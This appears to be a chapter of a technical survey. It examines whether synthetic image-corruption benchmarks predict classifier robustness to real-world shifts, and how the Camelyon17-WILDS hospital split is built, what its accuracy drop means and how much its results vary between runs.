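Like a low mCE, high accuracy on shifted photographs may only reflect a model's accuracy on all images. Taori and colleagues therefore ask how far a model's accuracy on a shifted test set exceeds that of ordinary models with the same accuracy on the standard test set. They call the difference effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ is a curve that predicts the second from the first. The curve was fitted to 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness. It is a straight line when both accuracies are plotted on a logit scale, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This scale stretches the ends of the range, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. The method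 depends on "accuracy on the line", the pattern in which the two accuracies rise together across many models.

Suppose standard models with 75% accuracy on ordinary photographs typically score 63% on a shifted set, and those with 80% typically score 69%. Model A scores 75% on the ordinary photographs and 66% on the shifted ones, so its effective robustness is 66 − 63 = 3 points. Model B scores 80% and 69%, so its effective robustness is zero, but it is still three points more accurate than A on the shifted photographs.

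Effective robustness alone therefore cannot show that a training method is useful. Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes. If applying a method to B produces A, the method has an effective robustness of 3 points and a relative robustness of −3. Adversarially trained models, which learn from images altered to fool them, showed a similar pattern. On a test of consistency across neighbouring video frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

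### Two hundred models on natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Among models with non-standard training, they compared robustness to image corruptions with effective robustness on natural test sets. The correlation was 0.24 on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set, and −0.01 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and cluttered scenes. It was 0.61 and 0.52 on two sets of video frames. A correlation of 0.24 means one quantity accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other, and a correlation of 0.61 means about 37%.

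The low figure for ImageNetV2 is weaker evidence against corruption benchmarks than it may seem. Clean accuracy predicted the standard models' ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, even the best exceeded the prediction by only about two points, which left very little for a corruption score to predict. ImageNetV2 photographs were also not chosen to be blurrier or noisier than the originals, so there is no obvious reason why resistance to blur and noise would help.

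Video frames often suffer from compression and motion blur, which may explain the higher correlations on the video sets. On one of the two sets, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images was 6.3 points more accurate than an ordinary one, and one trained on images with added Gaussian noise was 4.0 points more accurate. These gains did not carry over consistently to the other natural shifts.

Scores on some single corruption types, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, tracked robustness to the natural shifts better than the average over all types did. But models trained on brightness changes or Gaussian blur had no substantial effective robustness on those shifts. A score on a corruption can therefore indicate robustness even when training on that corruption does not produce it.

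### Blurry photographs, paintings and shopfronts

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion, partly in reply to an early version of Taori's study. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr by searching for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". They also built ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys and embroideries.

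The table gives error rates in per cent. All the models except the last are versions of ResNet-50. The simulated blur figures are averages over the four blur types in ImageNet-C.

| Model or training | Clean | Simulated blur | Real blur | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 | 62.8 |
| Self-attention layers | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 | 63.2 |
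| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 | 68.6 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| Stylised images | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 | 58.7 |

Models ranked in largely the same order on real blur as on simulated blur. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.88, and it rises to about 0.94 without the adversarially trained network, which performs poorly throughout. Better clean accuracy does not explain the result, because DeepAugment with AugMix has a slightly higher clean error than ordinary training but an error on real blur that is 7 points lower.

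The same method lowered error by 20 points on simulated blur, almost three times as much as on real blur. AugMix alone lowered it by 11 points on simulated blur and 4.3 on real blur. Someone who relied on the ImageNet-C figures would choose a good method but expect far too much from it. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate on real blur is also uncertain by about three points either way. Comparisons on the same photographs are more precise, but the four models between 54.2% and 54.8% are effectively tied.

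Data augmentation also helped on ImageNet-R, a natural shift with no algorithmic corruptions. Taori and colleagues confirmed this in the final version of their study, where DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there. The renditions in ImageNet-R differ from photographs mainly in texture, which these augmentation methods distort.

Tests of other shifts gave no such support. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2% on new pictures from those countries and 56.7% on pictures from France. With four augmentation methods, error on the French pictures ranged from 55.4% to 59.3%, so the best method reduced it by only 1.3 points. Switching to pictures from an older camera system or an earlier year hardly changed any network's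 error. In a clothing test that varied the garments' size, viewpoint and visibility, gains on the shifted pictures mostly matched gains on the familiar ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe ImageNet-C as "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". Their blur experiment supports this claim for blur, and their ImageNet-R results support it for some changes of texture. Their results on shopfront photographs are evidence against it as a general claim, and they conclude that no method they tested helped consistently across all the shifts.

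### When every score rises together

Scores on synthetic corruptions and real photographs can also correlate because both depend on the size of the model and its training data. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues compared 39 models on 23 robustness measures in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) and found that all the measures ranked the models similarly.

To test the effect of scale directly, they then pretrained a large network on between one million and 13 million images, for shorter or longer periods, and retrained each version on ImageNet. Compared with the shortest pretraining on the fewest images, the longest pretraining on the most images reduced error on the shifted test sets by 20% to 30% of its original value, with smaller gains on one set of video frames. Using the large network instead of a ResNet-50 reduced error by 5% to 20%. Longer training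 sometimes made the large network worse unless it had the full 13 million images.

Corruption scores, natural robustness and clean accuracy all rise with scale. In a collection of small and large models, a corruption score will therefore appear to predict natural robustness even if it adds no information beyond clean accuracy. Djolonga and colleagues tested how much information robustness measures add by trying to identify a model's family, such as ResNet or EfficientNet, from its scores. Adding a robustness measure to ImageNet accuracy usually helped little. Measures based on new photographs or video helped more than those made from ImageNet pictures, such as ImageNet-C. Telling model families apart is related to predicting accuracy in use, but it is a different task.

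A change can improve accuracy on real photographs without improving it on synthetic corruptions. Enlarging the test images often raised accuracy considerably on ObjectNet but rarely on ImageNet-C, whose images come at a fixed size, so enlarging them adds no detail.

Pretraining can also affect the two kinds of score differently. In the table above, pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images as ImageNet, reduced error by 6 points on simulated blur but by only 1.1 points on ImageNet-R. Pretraining a larger network on a billion Instagram pictures reduced its ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram has many artistic renditions, so ImageNet-R may not have been much of a shift for that network.

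The content of the training data seems to matter more than its quantity. When Taori and colleagues trained on random fractions of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) uses the same pattern to rule out training set size as the cause of CLIP's high effective robustness.

Effective robustness also has a weakness when models have different training data. It treats ImageNet as familiar data, but CLIP was trained on captioned web images. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) instead predicts accuracy on shifted data from accuracy on several test sets, which represent the models' different training sources. By this measure, CLIP models used without further training had no greater effective robustness than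 standard classifiers. The method requires full knowledge of each model's training data, which companies often keep private.

The choice of corruptions also matters, because a varied benchmark predicts losses of accuracy on natural test sets somewhat better than a narrow one of the same size. In their follow-up study, Laugros and colleagues drew thousands of small benchmarks at random from their six categories of corruption and compared 21 models' losses of accuracy on each with their losses on natural test sets. The average correlation with ObjectNet was 0.695 for benchmarks with six corruptions from only two categories, 0.757 for those with one corruption from each of the six categories, and 0.796 for those with three from each. For ImageNet-R, the corresponding correlations were 0.635, 0.678 and 0.707.

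These correlations look much higher than Taori's, but Laugros and colleagues used the raw drop in accuracy, whereas Taori subtracted the drop that a model's clean accuracy would predict.

### The same pictures through a real camera

In most of these comparisons, the simulated and natural test sets show different pictures. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, kept the pictures the same. In a dark room, they displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen and photographed each one many times with the same framing. They turned the room lights on or off and varied the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs.

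They retrained a ResNet-50 in several ways on the ImageNet pictures from the half of the dataset reserved for development, and tested each version on the other half. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Retraining | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and mirroring only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| With colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
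| With camera photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |

Digital augmentation gave the best score on ImageNet-C but did not help on the camera photographs in ImageNet-ES. Training on camera photographs gave the best score on ImageNet-ES and barely helped on ImageNet-C. Augmentation's gain of 6.4 points on ImageNet-C clearly did not carry over to ImageNet-ES. The score there fell by half a point, which is too little to show that augmentation does harm.

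However, the experiment used only about 1,000 original pictures for retraining, and a full training run with augmentation might have a different effect. Baek and colleagues also tested a published ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which scored 61.4% across all the manual camera settings, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They list this network as pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, so the augmentation may not explain the higher score. The network trained on camera photographs also had an advantage, since its training and test photographs were taken in the same room with the same equipment.

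A bright screen is also a poor substitute for a solid object that reflects light. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) adds 192,000 photographs of objects that do not emit light, taken under a wider range of lighting.

In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both sets to study which pictures a model will get wrong. They applied nine corruption types at two severities to 1,000 original pictures and recorded the probability each of 44 classifiers gave to the correct label. For each classifier, they then took the pictures it got right without corruption and ranked them by the average probability it gave to the correct label under corruption, from lowest to highest.

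Under fairly mild conditions, the 20% of pictures ranked riskiest by their scores on digital corruptions contained 67% of the failures in photographs of a screen and 45% of those in photographs of prints. A random 20% would contain about 20% of the failures, and ranking by the model's confidence on the clean picture found 58% and 36%. Digital corruptions therefore help predict physical failures beyond what the clean picture provides. When Wei and colleagues swapped the scores between pictures of the same class, the predictions got worse, so the scores reflect the individual picture as well as its class. The scores can help a developer decide which pictures to test physically, but they do not establish which of two models will do better with a real camera.

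### Real weather

Driving data allows a comparison of simulated and real weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models had all been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The researchers applied the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes pictures at severity 3, and compared each model's results on these with its results on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar scenes taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

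| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Model rankings on synthetic corruptions carried over well to real photographs for snow, but poorly for fog and night. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, and simulated snow predicted performance in real snow well, although it looks unlike real snow to people. A corruption's name and appearance therefore don't reliably indicate what it predicts.

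Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average correlation that researchers do not need to photograph bad conditions. But their correlations use raw scores. A better segmentation model tends to do better in any weather, which could produce much of the 0.759 without a link between simulated and real damage. The correlation for fog was weak even though differences in overall model quality could have raised it too. The weak result may partly reflect a mismatch in strength between simulated and real fog. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset with graded fog, notes that ACDC has only about 1,000 fog photographs, of uncalibrated density.

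*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, tries to avoid such mismatches by requiring each severity of its simulated rain and snow to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the corresponding image statistic in real rainy or snowy photographs. Models may still rank differently on simulated and real weather.

Which model is more accurate can depend on how the corruption is simulated. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) compared DPVO and DROID-SLAM, two learned systems that work out a camera's path from its video, on the same recorded drive under different corruptions. With simple image edits such as blur and changed contrast, DPVO was more accurate in 30 of 43 comparisons. With effects such as rain, fog and low light, most of which take account of depth or camera physics, DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33.

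They then compared three combined corruptions with real drives. DROID-SLAM's path error was 18 metres smaller than DPVO's in simulated rain and 16 metres smaller in real rain. DROID-SLAM also had the smaller error in simulated fog and on the real drive paired with it, a cloudy winter morning. In evening light, its error was 5.5 metres smaller than DPVO's in the simulation but 10.9 metres larger on the real drive.

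This is weak evidence either way. Even if the simulations had no predictive value, there would be a 50% chance that at least two of the three would indicate the right winner. The real drives also used a different camera and different routes from the simulated ones, and the better system varied from route to route even in clear conditions, so the reversal in the evening may be due to the route rather than the light. The contrast between the simple and depth-based corruptions is more reliable because the route stayed the same in that comparison.

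### Which claim the evidence supports

For some kinds of damage, the evidence supports the narrower claim that synthetic scores predict which models will do better on real photographs. The evidence is strongest for blur, where the ranking of training methods held on real photographs and clean accuracy does not explain the match. Snow has a higher correlation than most conditions, but the evidence lacks a check on whether clean accuracy explains it. For fog, night and camera settings, the simulations tested so far are poor guides to which model to choose, though better simulations might help. Even a reliable ranking does not predict the size of the gain on real photographs, as the results for blur show.

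There is little evidence that scores on synthetic corruptions predict performance on real photographs in general. Resistance to corruptions had no relation to effective robustness on ObjectNet, and augmentation hardly helped with French shopfronts. Both tests are difficult because of what the pictures show, and a model can be completely unaffected by noise and blur without having learned what a French pharmacy looks like.

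## How is the Camelyon17 hospital split built, and how large is the drop it shows?

Camelyon17-WILDS tests models on a natural shift, the change from one hospital to another. Its images are small squares of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to recognise which contain cancer. Models train on images from three hospitals, and the final test uses images from an unseen hospital. NanoPath, a suite of tests for pathology models, includes this dataset.

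### The slides

To find out whether a breast cancer has spread, doctors inject a dye or tracer near the tumour and remove the first lymph node it reaches. A laboratory cuts thin sections from the node, stains them so that the cells show up under a microscope, and mounts them on glass slides. A scanner turns each slide into a whole-slide image, which can have around ten billion pixels.

*1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) describes 1,000 slide images from five medical centres in the Netherlands, 200 from each. Most of these lymph nodes contain no cancer, so the team made sure to include enough slides with large tumours, small tumours and isolated tumour cells. Experienced observers outlined every area of tumour on 50 slides, ten per centre, with the help of a neighbouring section of the same tissue, stained differently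 to make cancer cells much easier to see. A second person then checked the outlines.

The colours of stained tissue differ between laboratories, and scanners add further differences. The five centres used only three scanners. Three centres had their slides scanned on one machine at Radboud University Medical Center, and the other two used scanners of different makes. Moving to a new hospital in this dataset may therefore change both the staining and the scanner, or only the staining.

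Litjens and colleagues collected the slides for a public competition, which Bándi, Geessink and colleagues (2019) describe in *From Detection of Individual Metastases to Classification of Lymph Node Status*. According to the competition page, CAMELYON17, entrants must determine how far the cancer has spread in each patient. The organisers assembled each artificial "patient" from a single centre's slides. The training and test sets both had slides from all five centres, so the competition did not test generalisation to new hospitals.

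### From slides to patches

Koh and colleagues turned the 50 outlined slides into a simpler task, in four steps:

1. **Shrinking.** They used a copy of each slide at a quarter of its full width and height. One pixel then covers about a thousandth of a millimetre, much less than a cell.
2. **Cutting.** They cut the slide into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, moving 32 pixels at a time, so neighbouring patches overlap. Each patch is just under a tenth of a millimetre wide.
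3. **Labelling.** A patch counts as tumour if at least one pixel in its central 32-by-32 square lies inside a tumour outline. It counts as normal if it has no tumour and normal tissue fills at least 20% of the central square. The team discarded patches whose centre was mostly empty glass.
4. **Balancing.** They kept all the tumour patches, except on one slide that had more tumour patches than normal ones. They then drew normal patches at random until each hospital had equal numbers of both in each part of the split.

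The central squares sit side by side without overlapping, so each piece of tissue determines the label of only one patch. The other eight-ninths of the patch shows the surrounding tissue. A patch with tumour only in that surrounding area is not labelled as a tumour patch, however much tumour is there.

Balancing makes accuracy easy to interpret. Most of the tissue on these slides is normal, so a model that always answered "normal" could score very well on unbalanced patches, but it scores 50% on balanced ones. Accuracy on the balanced patches is therefore different from the accuracy a pathologist would see on whole slides.

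The procedure also gives large tumours most of the weight. A round tumour 2 mm across, the size at which pathologists start calling it a macro-metastasis, produces more than 3,000 tumour patches. One 0.2 mm across, the lower limit for a micro-metastasis, produces about 50. A model could therefore miss many of the smallest tumours and lose very little accuracy.

### The split

| Part | Patches | Slides | Hospitals |
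|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 302,436 | 30 | Three |
| ID validation | 33,560 | The same 30 | The same three |
| OOD validation | 34,904 | 10 | A fourth |
| OOD test | 85,054 | 10 | A fifth |

Every hospital contributed ten slides, but the test hospital has more than twice as many patches as the OOD validation hospital. This is because the balancing takes more patches of both kinds from slides with more tumour.

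The 85,054 test patches come from only ten slides. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that patches from one slide show the same piece of lymph node, and that patches from one hospital share its staining and scanning. If the patches were independent, chance in their selection would shift measured accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points either way. Because they are not, the measurement is much less precise than that.

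Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital as the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, so the drop there is probably larger than at a typical hospital. With ordinary training, accuracy was 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Part of this difference arises because the team stopped training when accuracy at the fourth hospital was highest, which raises the first figure.

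The split has no in-distribution (ID) test set. The WILDS site lists only four labelled parts for this dataset, while the camera-trap dataset in the same collection has both an ID validation set and an ID test set. Koh and colleagues explain that in practice nobody would have labels for only a random selection of a slide's patches. This reason is sensible but applies equally to the ID validation patches, which supply the accuracy on familiar data in the headline result.

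### What counts as familiar data

A drop is the difference between two scores. The lower score always comes from training a model on the training domains and testing it on the test domains. The higher score can come from several different experiments, and Koh and colleagues describe five.

| Comparison | The model trains on | The score comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | Training domains | New data from the training domains | The test domains may simply be harder |
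| Test-to-test | Test domains | New data from the test domains | Needs a great deal of labelled data from the test domains |
| Mixed-to-test | Both | New data from the test domains | The model has to fit both, which may lower its score |
| Random split | A random part of all the data | The rest | The two scores use different test data |
| Average | The usual training data | All groups together | Compares an average with the worst group |

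Train-to-train is the cheapest, because one trained model supplies both scores. Its weakness is easiest to see in symbols. Write $A(P \to Q)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on data from $P$ and tested on new data from $Q$. The train-to-train gap then has two parts:

$$\begin{aligned} A(P^{\text{train}} \to P^{\text{train}}) - A(P^{\text{train}} \to P^{\text{test}}) = {} & \big[A(P^{\text{train}} \to P^{\text{train}}) - A(P^{\text{test}} \to P^{\text{test}})\big] \\ & + \big[A(P^{\text{test}} \to P^{\text{test}}) - A(P^{\text{train}} \to P^{\text{test}})\big] \end{aligned}$$

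The first bracket measures how much the two sets of domains differ in difficulty when each has a model trained for it. The second is the test-to-test gap, which isolates the performance lost by training on the wrong domains, because it keeps the test data fixed.

Koh and colleagues measured both parts on ENCODE, a genetics dataset they considered for WILDS, where models predict where the protein MAX attaches to DNA. In one split, a model trained on cell types other than liver scored 68.3 on those types and 45.0 on liver cells, a train-to-train gap of 23.3 points. A model trained on liver cells scored only 57.6 on them. So 10.7 points of the gap reflect the difficulty of the liver data, which were noisier than most, and the other 12.6 reflect the shift.

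The first bracket can also be negative, and then a train-to-train comparison understates the harm. On RxRx1-WILDS, where models recognise genetic treatments from pictures of cells, the drop on new experimental batches was 6.0 points in the train-to-train comparison and 9.9 in the mixed-to-test comparison.

Train-to-train is more trustworthy when there are many domains and the training domains are chosen at random. The WILDS camera-trap dataset has 323 cameras, which were randomly assigned to the parts of the split, so the test cameras should be about as difficult as the others. Camelyon17-WILDS has only one test hospital, which was chosen because its images look different.

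A full test-to-test comparison was not feasible for any WILDS dataset. The comparison is fair only if the model gets as much training data from the test domains as the original model got from the training domains. For Camelyon17-WILDS, that would require about 300,000 labelled patches from the test hospital, in addition to those used for testing.

### 22.9 points or 11.9

Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 image network from scratch on patches from the three training hospitals, using ordinary training. Averaged over ten runs, which varied widely, it was 93.2% accurate on the ID validation patches and 70.3% accurate at the test hospital. This gap of 22.9 percentage points is the headline result for Camelyon17-WILDS. It is called a train-to-train gap because the ID patches come from the same hospitals as the training data.

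They also made a mixed-to-test comparison, moving one randomly chosen slide from the test hospital into the training set and testing on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine was 71.0% without the extra slide and 82.9% with it, a gap of 11.9 points. Adding the slide therefore removed two-fifths of the errors, although it held only about 6% of the test patches (roughly 5,000) and made up less than 2% of the enlarged training set.

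This is good evidence that the patches from the test hospital are not too difficult in themselves. Koh and colleagues think 11.9 points probably underestimates the effect of the shift, because a model trained on more slides from the test hospital would probably do even better. They moved only one slide into the training set, to leave enough for testing.

The spread between runs gives the 11.9 points a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 20 points. This interval covers only chance in training, and a different slide might have helped more or less. The extra slide also raised the number of training hospitals from three to four, so a slide from any other hospital might have brought some of the same benefit. Adding a slide from the fourth hospital instead would be a useful check.

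Of the 22.9-point drop, removing one slide from the test set accounts for 0.7 points and the mixed-to-test gap for 11.9. The other 10.3 are the difference between 93.2% on the ID validation patches and 82.9% at the test hospital when the extra slide is added to training. Some of this may be an effect of the shift that training on a single slide did not remove. Some may be due to harder patches at the test hospital, and some to ID validation patches that are unusually easy for a model trained on the same slides.

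### Shared slides and shared pixels

The staining, patients and slides at the test hospital are all new to the model. The ID validation patches come from slides that the model trained on, so they show the same tumours with the same staining. The train-to-train gap therefore includes the drop in accuracy from moving to a new slide, which would occur even within the same hospital.

The patches are also cut so that they overlap, which makes them even more similar. A patch shares two-thirds of its pixels with each patch directly above, below or beside it, and up to 24 other patches overlap it in all. The central square that determines its label appears in full in the border of each of its eight immediate neighbours.

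The ID validation set holds almost exactly a tenth of the patches from the training hospitals. Suppose its creators drew that tenth at random, as their explanation for the missing ID test set suggests. A validation patch deep inside a large tumour has four direct neighbours, all of which were kept during balancing on nearly every slide. The probability that none of the four is in the training set is $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000. So for almost every such patch, the model has trained on a neighbour that shares two-thirds of its pixels and is also labelled "tumour".

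Normal patches overlap less, because the balancing kept only a random selection of them. It is also unclear how much accuracy the model gains from the overlap. Training on 27 slides from the three training hospitals and testing on the other three slides would measure this, because the tissue would be new but the staining familiar. The mixed-to-test comparison avoids the problem, because its extra training slide is not among the nine in the test.

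### The choice of model

The gap also depends on how researchers choose the model. For the headline figures, Koh and colleagues chose the training settings and the stopping point based on accuracy at the fourth hospital. When they used the ID validation patches instead, accuracy on those patches rose to 98.7% and accuracy at the test hospital fell to 65.8%.

| Comparison | Familiar data (%) | New hospital (%) | Gap (points) |
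|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train, model chosen on the fourth hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Train-to-train, model chosen on ID validation | 98.7 | 65.8 | 32.9 |
| Mixed-to-test | 82.9 | 71.0 | 11.9 |
| Train-to-train, with the fourth hospital as the test | 93.2 | 84.9 | 8.3 |

All four gaps come from ordinary training on the same 50 slides. The largest is four times the smallest. Both are somewhat biased, because the 98.7% comes from the patches that the team used to choose the model and the 84.9% from the hospital used for the same purpose.

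Koh and colleagues note that choosing models on OOD validation data slightly lowers accuracy on familiar data, which makes the gaps in WILDS slightly too small. The loss was well under one point for most of the datasets on which they tried both OOD and in-distribution validation data, but it was 5.5 points for Camelyon17-WILDS. The headline gap is therefore smaller than the one to expect when tuning a model only on data from the hospitals already available, and probably larger than the drop caused by the change of hospital alone.

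### The shifts that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues wanted each WILDS dataset to show a large drop in performance and to have a shift that occurs in real applications. They wanted the training data to come from several domains, so that a method has some chance of learning what stays constant across them. They also describe shifts that did not qualify.

Two of these came from BDD100K, a set of American driving pictures. The task was to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as cars and pedestrians, appeared in each picture. A model trained on a mixture of day and night pictures was 87.1% accurate on a similar mixture and 89.7% on pictures taken outside daytime. A model trained on pictures from New York was 87.9% accurate there and 86.9% in California.

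Koh and colleagues point out that other researchers did find losses at night when models had to draw a box around each object or label every pixel. They suggest that seeing a car's tail lights is enough to tell that a car is present, but not to trace its outline. The same change in lighting can therefore harm one task but not another. These were also train-to-train comparisons, so night pictures may have been easier for this task, which would hide some of the harm.

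Customer reviews give better evidence that some shifts do little harm, because the team could run test-to-test comparisons on them. The task was to predict a review's star rating from its text. Models trained on Amazon reviews up to 2013 scored at most 1.1 points lower on any later year than models trained on reviews from the later years. On Yelp reviews the largest loss was about 3 points. On new product categories, the loss was 7.8 points for clothing, 2.0 for pet supplies, and smaller or absent for most others.

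A shift can be harmful and still be absent from WILDS. The shift to liver cells in ENCODE caused a large drop in performance by either comparison. Koh and colleagues left the dataset out for other reasons, such as that cell types differed greatly in difficulty and their models did not fit all the types at once.

WILDS only included datasets with a large drop in performance, so the drops on all ten do not show that shifts usually hurt. The test hospital in Camelyon17-WILDS was also chosen for being the most distinctive. The dataset shows that a change of hospital can lower a tissue classifier's accuracy by more than ten points, but not how often that happens.

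## Why do results on the Camelyon17 split vary so much, and what has raised them?

With ordinary training, accuracy at the test hospital depends heavily on the random seed. The ten runs behind the headline average of 70.3% had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. If runs follow a normal distribution, about a third would score below 64% or above 77%. Someone who reported only the best of ten such runs would typically get about 80%.

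Later methods have raised accuracy at this hospital above 90%. Most of them vary the colours of the training images or start from a pretrained network.

### Four training methods over ten runs

Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with three methods that use the hospital labels. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The OOD validation patches come from the fourth hospital and the test patches from the fifth.

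| Training | ID validation | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 93.2 (5.2) | 84.9 (3.1) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| Group DRO | 93.7 (5.2) | 85.5 (2.2) | 68.4 (7.3) |
| IRM | 91.6 (7.7) | 86.2 (1.4) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| CORAL | 95.4 (3.6) | 86.2 (1.4) | 59.5 (7.7) |

Group DRO minimises the loss at whichever training hospital has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. IRM penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between hospitals. CORAL penalises differences between hospitals in the means and covariances of the network's last-layer features.

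The comparison slightly favours ordinary training, because Koh and colleagues chose the learning rate and similar settings for it and reused them for the other methods. They tuned only the penalty weights of IRM and CORAL. For each, the smallest weight they tried gave the best accuracy at the fourth hospital, so the table shows mild versions of these two methods.

### Which differences are due to chance?

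The standard deviation $s$ describes how much single runs differ. The uncertainty of an average over $R$ runs is its standard error, which shrinks as $R$ grows. For ordinary training with ten runs and with three, it is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{R}} = \frac{6.4}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 2.0, \qquad \frac{6.4}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 3.7$$

Ordinary training beat Group DRO by 1.9 points. Both averages are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference combines the two:

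$$\sqrt{\frac{6.4^2}{10} + \frac{7.3^2}{10}} \approx 3.1$$

The difference between Group DRO and ordinary training is smaller than its standard error. A 95% interval runs from about 4.5 points in favour of Group DRO to about 8 points in favour of ordinary training, so these results cannot show which method is better. If the true difference were 1.9 points, each method would need about 100 runs for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

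CORAL scored 10.8 points below ordinary training. This difference has a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 17 points, so chance in training is unlikely to explain it. IRM scored 6.1 points below ordinary training, which is borderline because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

With three runs per method, even the difference between CORAL and ordinary training would have been unclear, because its standard error would have been 5.8 points. Three runs is the usual number for WILDS datasets, but Koh and colleagues ask for ten from anyone who submits a Camelyon17-WILDS result to their leaderboard.

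A difference that is too large to be due to chance can still depend on the training settings. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, ran each method 20 times with a larger batch size. Ordinary training averaged 65.2% and a version of CORAL averaged 62.3%. The 2.9-point difference has a standard error of about 4, so the second experiment is not clear evidence that CORAL does harm.

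### Slides and hospitals

These standard errors cover only the luck of training. They describe how the average would change if someone repeated the runs and tested them on the same ten slides from the same hospital. A researcher who wants to know how a method does at new hospitals in general faces two further sources of uncertainty, and a rough formula for all three is

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{slide}}^2}{10} + \sigma_{\text{hospital}}^2$$

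Here the three $\sigma$s are the standard deviations between seeds, between slides from one hospital and between hospitals. More runs shrink only the first term. If accuracy varied between slides with a standard deviation of 10 points, the slides would add a standard error of 3.2 points however many times the researcher trained the model, which is more than the 2.0 points from training. The true contribution would be larger, because some slides supply far more patches than others and the average depends mostly on those. Researchers can't estimate the last term from a single test hospital.

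Comparisons between two methods are somewhat safer, because a difficult slide tends to lower both scores. But one method may suit these ten slides particularly well, and running more seeds would not reveal that.

### Other runs of the same baseline

Several later studies repeated ordinary training on this split, including *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (Hong, 2026), which also proposes a new training method, and *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026). All the results below come from a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch. The standard deviation for Gao and colleagues is their published standard error multiplied by the square root of 20.

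| Study | Runs | Fifth hospital (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, model chosen on the fourth hospital | 10 | 70.3 | 6.4 |
| Koh and colleagues, model chosen on ID validation | 10 | 65.8 | 4.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | 20 | 65.2 | 11.6 |
| Hong | 5 | 63.9 | 11.3 |
| Vadlamani and colleagues | 1 | 67.3 | – |

The five averages are compatible with one another, given the spread between runs. But the original 70.3% is the highest, so a new method shows a smaller gain over it than over a baseline from the new method's own study. A score of 75%, for example, is 5 points above the original average and 11 above Hong's.

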